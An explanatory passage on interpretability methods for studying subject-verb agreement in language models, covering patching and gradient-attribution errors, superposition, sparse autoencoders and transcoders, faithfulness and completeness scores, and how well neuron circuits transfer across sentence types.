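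The test for a disconnected part would also be of little use for single neurons. In GPT-2 small, on average at least three quarters of a neuron's squared length lies in the disconnected part (2,304/3,072), so removing that part would leave a very different direction that mixes many neurons. Hidden pathways in later layers are still possible because patching a neuron can create an unnatural combination with its neighbours.

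### Errors in gradient estimates

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect by multiplying the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient of the logit difference. The earlier example of neuron P showed that it can miss an effect completely. It can also exaggerate one. Suppose a later neuron responds only when $h$ rises above 1, so that

$$\mathrm{LD} = 2 - 4\max(0,\, h - 1)$$

and $h$ is 0.4 after "boy" and 2.0 after "boys". The true effect of patching is −4 in one direction and +4 in the other. At 0.4 the gradient is 0, so the estimate for inserting the plural value is 0. At 2.0 the gradient is −4, so the estimate for restoring the singular value is −4 × (−1.6) = 6.4, which is 60% too large. Averaging the gradient along the path corrects both estimates, as it did for P.

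For smooth functions, the error is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(h_k' - h_k)^2\, \frac{\partial^2\, \mathrm{LD}}{\partial h_k^2}$$

so doubling the change in activation makes the error about four times as large. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a preprint, found a related pattern in pretrained models. They damaged prompts, for example by deleting or misspelling words, and moved the residual stream gradually from its clean state towards its damaged one. At a quarter of the distance, gradient estimates closely matched the true change in the logit. At the full distance in the last layer, the errors were about six to eight times as large on prompts where the damage led to a wrong answer as on prompts where the model still answered correctly.

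This is a concern for agreement experiments because their input pairs are meant to change the answer. But Garg and Beck moved the whole residual stream at one position. Patching one neuron is usually a much smaller step, so the errors should tend to be smaller too. Researchers can check how far the estimates are off by estimating effects from both runs, then patching the highest-ranked neurons and a sample of low-ranked ones.

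### Effects that do not add up

The effects of single neurons may not add up to their joint effect, even when each is measured exactly. Suppose restoring two neurons together has an effect of 1. If both are needed, restoring either one alone has no effect, so the separate effects add up to 0. If either is enough, each has an effect of 1 on its own, so the separate effects add up to 2.

Zhang and Nanda found that restoring neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect in probability, the peak effects of restoring three, five or ten layers together were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums. Using probability could explain part of this excess, but joint effects were typically at least 20% larger than the sums with the other measures and corruption methods too. Zhang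 and Nanda suggest that the layers may perform some of the computation jointly, or that restoring them together may block corrupted information from passing between them.

Changing single neurons one at a time can also understate their combined effect. In models where Ahmad and colleagues found two core neurons for judging whether a statement was true, they weakened the signal in one or both and measured how later directions responded. When they weakened it slightly, changing both neurons produced a larger response than the sum of the separate responses. They attribute the difference to the unaltered neuron, which still supplies its share of the signal when only the other is weakened.

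Patching a single neuron can also mislead when another neuron cancels its effect. Suppose R and S are both 1 after singular subjects and −1 after plural ones, and together they contribute $2h_R - 2h_S$ to the logit difference. Patching R from singular to plural changes the difference by −4, patching S changes it by +4, and patching both changes nothing. Each neuron affects the verb when patched alone, but on ordinary sentences their combined contribution is always zero. Makelov and colleagues think strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common, though the neurons in pythia-1b that favour the wrong verb show that partial opposition occurs. We can look for cancellation by patching the whole MLP layer at the same position. If patching R has a large effect but patching the layer has almost none, other neurons in the layer are probably cancelling R's contribution.

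## Is a single neuron the right thing to test?

A model can spread one feature over many neurons, and one neuron can help to represent several features. A neuron with little effect on the verb may therefore be a small part of a feature that has a large effect.

### A feature on the diagonal

Suppose two neurons respond both to the subject's number and to whether the subject is a person, which helps the model choose between "who" and "which". The last two columns give the logit differences:

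| Subject | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | "greets" minus "greet" | "who" minus "which" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| boys | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| car | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| cars | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The verb preference is $h_1 + h_2$ and the pronoun preference is $h_1 - h_2$. If we plot the two activations against each other, singular and plural subjects differ along one diagonal, and people and things differ along the other, so neither feature lies along the axis of a single neuron.

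Both neurons have a mean of zero. If we set $h_1$ to zero, the verb preferences become 0, −2, 2 and 0, so their average strength falls from 2 to 1. The average strength of the pronoun preferences also halves. Ablating $h_2$ instead halves both by the same amount. From these results we could correctly conclude that each neuron matters somewhat for the verb and isn't specific to it, but we would miss that the two neurons together carry number perfectly. If we remove the number direction, by subtracting the average of the two activations from each, every verb preference becomes 0 and the pronoun preferences don't change.

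Patching has the same problem. If we set $h_1$ to its value for "boys" while the model reads "boy", both activations are 0. The verb preference moves only halfway to its plural value, and the preference for "who" disappears, even though "boys" also refers to people.

The more neurons share a feature, the less each one matters. If 200 neurons contributed equally to a logit difference of 3, ablating one would lower it by only 0.015. A model may also represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so removing even exactly the right direction slightly disturbs other features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes superposition as perhaps the most significant obstacle to interpreting neurons.

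How widely a model spreads number depends on the model and on how long it has trained. Yao and colleagues counted how many MLP neurons at the subject it took to reach 50% on two measures. Their necessity is the share of the verb preference that disappears when the neurons are set to their means, and their sufficiency is the normalised effect of inserting the neurons' values from the other sentence of a minimal pair. (Li and Subramani define necessity differently.)

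| Model | Neurons needed at step 2,000 | Neurons needed at step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-1b | 555 | 31 |
| pythia-410m, eight stable training runs | 345–766 | 6–58 |
| pythia-410m, two runs with sudden setbacks | 446 and 491 | 255 and 30 |

These counts are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. Even so, the counts at the end of training differ almost tenfold across the eight stable runs, which share one architecture. Testing one neuron could show a clear effect in one of these models and almost none in another that handles agreement about as well.

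### Directions and autoencoder features

One alternative is to test a learned direction, as distributed alignment search does. In pythia-1b, a single attention head carries most of the information about grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues patched the head's 256-dimensional value output, which is the information it copies from earlier words. Sufficiency was 68% when they patched the whole output, 71% when they patched one learned direction, and −3% when they patched the other 255 dimensions together. The close match between the direction and the whole output is reassuring because, in the case of Makelov and colleagues' misleading MLP direction, patching the direction had a large effect even though patching the whole layer did not.

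A single neuron can also read grammatical number from a direction. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found an attention head in Gemma 2B that writes the subject's number along one direction, which later neurons read. In the MLP of the same layer, neuron 2069 supplied most of the layer's contribution to the logit difference. Its positive activations promoted plural verbs, and its negative activations promoted singular verbs. This neuron is reasonable to test on its own, although a single coordinate of the head's output might not be.

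To learn a direction, we need to know in advance which feature we are looking for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require this. It learns to approximate an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few fixed directions:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. Training keeps the error small and penalises the features' total activation, so most features are 0 on any given input.

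The error makes it harder to use these features as a replacement for neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M with 64 times as many features as the activation vectors had coordinates, and the errors still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Leaving the error out gives later layers a vector that the model didn't produce, while keeping it leaves part of the explanation uninterpreted. Marks and colleagues kept the errors as separate units in their circuits, and found that removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model.

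On subject-verb agreement, circuits with fewer than 100 units explained most of Pythia-70M's preference for the correct verb, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison is uneven, so this result is weaker evidence against neurons than it seems. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that each error unit is a whole vector but counts as one unit. They also used "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the attention outputs, MLP outputs or residual stream, not an MLP activation before the down-projection.

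### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B using the activations before the down-projection. They used the four sentence types from Marks and colleagues, with openings such as "The parents", "The athlete that the managers", "The athlete that the managers like" and "The secretaries near the cars". For each type, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences, took the top $k$ as the circuit, and tested that circuit on 40 other pairs.

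Let $m(M)$ be the intact model's average logit difference, $m(C)$ the average when every unit outside the circuit $C$ is at its mean, and $m(\varnothing)$ the average when all the units are. Writing $\overline{C}$ for the units outside the circuit, the two scores are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

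Suppose the average is 3.0 in the intact model and 0.2 with every unit ablated. If it is 2.8 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is (2.8 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2) = 0.93. If it is 0.3 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is (0.3 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2) = 0.04. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

A circuit needs to score well on both faithfulness and completeness. In the earlier example, either neuron P or neuron Q is enough to produce the full verb preference. A circuit containing only P therefore has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst value, because Q still produces the full preference when P is ablated.

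### Integrated gradients and RelP

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at every token position, so Arora and colleagues ranked them with gradients. Their first method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient as a neuron moves from its value $h'$ on the other sentence to its value $h$ on the current one:

$$\text{IG} = (h - h') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h' + \alpha(h - h')} d\alpha$$

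The same averaging gave the true effect for neuron P in the section on patching. Arora and colleagues approximated the average with ten steps, so the scores are estimates.

Another version changes the input gradually instead of the neurons, and it can misjudge a neuron whose activation changes unevenly. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proves that this version can rank contributions in the wrong order. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path and then stays at 1. The gradient is 2 during the rise and 0 afterwards, so the true effect is 2. But the average gradient over the whole path is 1, and multiplying it by the neuron's total change of 1 gives an estimate of 1. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead multiply the gradient at each step by the neuron's change during that step, which gives 2. Arora and colleagues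 changed the neurons themselves in equal steps, so this particular error doesn't apply to their scores.

The second method, relevance patching or RelP, needs only one backward pass. It calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the current sentence. In Llama, a neuron's activation is a product,

$$h_k = g_k\,\sigma(g_k)\,u_k$$

where $g_k$ and $u_k$ are two different weighted sums of the residual stream and $\sigma$ is a function with values between 0 and 1. RelP holds $\sigma(g_k)$, the attention weights and the normalisation scales at their current values. It then multiplies the gradient by $h - h'$, as attribution patching does.

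Freezing these quantities helps where the ordinary gradient is misleading. At $g_k = -1.28$, the product $g_k\,\sigma(g_k)$ is −0.28 but its slope is zero, so the ordinary gradient assigns no credit through $g_k$ to the neurons that produced it. With $\sigma(g_k)$ fixed at 0.22, the slope is 0.22, and those neurons get credit for the whole −0.28.

Multiplying each factor in the remaining product of $g_k$ and $u_k$ by its gradient counts the product twice. If the factors are 3 and 2, each receives 6, for a total of 12, although their product is only 6. RelP therefore halves the gradient through such products.

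Arora and colleagues then tested the selected circuits in the original model. For Yao and colleagues' circuit in pythia-1b, the choice of method made little difference. All 18 of its neurons ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients.

### About 200 neurons for agreement

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four sentence types. This is less than 0.05% of the neurons at one token position. The same neuron at two positions counts twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

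Where the MLP was measured made the largest difference. The hundredfold reduction from using activations instead of MLP output coordinates, mentioned in the first section, appeared even with integrated gradients, although the model has 3.5 times as many activations as output coordinates. This is probably because a neuron's output vector usually has nonzero values in most coordinates, so keeping one neuron's contribution can require keeping thousands of coordinates. The highest-scoring output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations were spread more evenly through the model.

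With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features did. RelP closed that gap. The main findings also held in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in Llama when Arora and colleagues ranked the units without using the second sentence of each pair. *RelP* (2025) also reports that its method found more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients did for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. But on a benchmark of circuits made from attention heads and whole MLP layers, RelP's average score in Llama was the same as that of a simpler gradient method.

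These results weaken the earlier argument that neurons are too diffuse for circuits, because Arora and colleagues compared neurons and features in the same model with the same tests. They don't show that agreement depends on a few neurons that we could study one at a time. A circuit of 200 neurons can be small compared with the model even if most of those neurons have weak individual effects. When Arora and colleagues removed connections between neurons as well, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. The 200 neurons also aren't the whole mechanism, because the main experiment tests only MLP neurons and leaves the attention blocks that carry grammatical number between words working throughout.

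### Are learned features mostly neurons?

Some features learned from models are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP layer using sparse features. They called a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely matched those of one neuron. Neuron features accounted for about half or more of all feature activations in the late layers of most of the models, but were rare in the early layers.

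Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron features are the only ones with a stable counterpart in the original MLP. Their comparison of separate training runs supports this only partly. In the smallest transcoders they compared, neuron features made up 78% of the features that reappeared in a second run, compared with 48% in the largest. So other learned features can recur too, although recurrence alone doesn't show that the model uses them.

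When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only an MLP's most active neurons and trained a linear correction to their output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. But the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output vectors more accurately and were much better at representing specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of these phrases, the text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase, while for neurons this was true of almost none. The study doesn't test agreement, but it suggests that the better unit depends on the layer and on how specific the feature is.

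### Neurons with several roles

Knowing that a neuron belongs to a circuit doesn't tell us what it represents. Arora and colleagues examined the texts that most strongly activated neurons in a 500-unit circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". These are three of the neurons:

| Neuron | Strong positive activations | Strong negative activations |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, neuron 11158 | English "it" | Russian nouns and pronouns, such as the word for "person" |
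| Layer 30, neuron 13476 | The end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" | Plural verb and noun forms in other languages |
| Layer 19, neuron 12056 | Apparently, plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese | Plural subjects in English |

A neuron in Llama can take large values of either sign because the factor $u_k$ can be positive or negative. The neuron may respond to different things with each sign, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat it as two features. They also found that activations of a single sign can have several meanings. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they looked only at the strongest activations, but harder to interpret when they sampled the whole range.

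This matters for agreement because a sentence in the test set may activate a neuron only moderately, where its meaning is least clear. Some of the automatic descriptions in Arora and colleagues' study were little help. For the layer 19 neuron, the description of the positive side mentioned the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), and the description of the negative side mentioned references to objects or concepts. Neither mentioned plural English subjects. The descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested had similar problems.

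### Do the circuits hold up on other sentences?

Arora and colleagues used held-out sentences of the same four types, so their results say little about other sentences. The smaller circuit in pythia-1b provides a better test. Yao and colleagues built it from sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, then tried it on others:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
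| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |
| The guard near the doctors often | not reported | 42% |

The circuit worked well on most of these sentences, and its sufficiency was also above 80% with new subjects, new verbs or extra adjectives. But adding an adverb before the verb roughly halved it. Yao and colleagues designed this test to check whether the late neurons depend on the word before the verb being a noun, and the result suggests that they do. Most of the Wikipedia sentences have openings like "The walls of the nave", so they test new words more than new sentence structures.

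These scores also depend heavily on the attention head. On the original sentences, the head alone scored 67% for necessity and 68% for sufficiency, so adding the 18 neurons raised the scores by only 11 and 15 points. Ten of the neurons act before the head, and patching the head already includes much of their effect. The whole circuit's scores are therefore weak evidence of how much any one neuron contributes.

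In GPT-2 small, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found less consistency between sentence types. They identified a separate circuit for each sentence, and these circuits consisted of connections between attention heads and MLP layers instead of neurons. The agreement sentences fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task. Low overlap alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because two circuits can contain different connections and still work on each other's sentences.

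In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this kind of transfer directly on four tasks, none of which involved agreement. They compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as name completion with two people or with three. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

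A circuit with high faithfulness can also combine several mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, Rai and colleagues found one circuit for addition and another for remembering which object was in which box, and each failed at the other's task. They then searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as each separate circuit's on its own task. Nearly all its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits. An agreement circuit with high average faithfulness could likewise combine neurons that the model uses for different nouns or different kinds of sentence, even if no single sentence depends on all of them.
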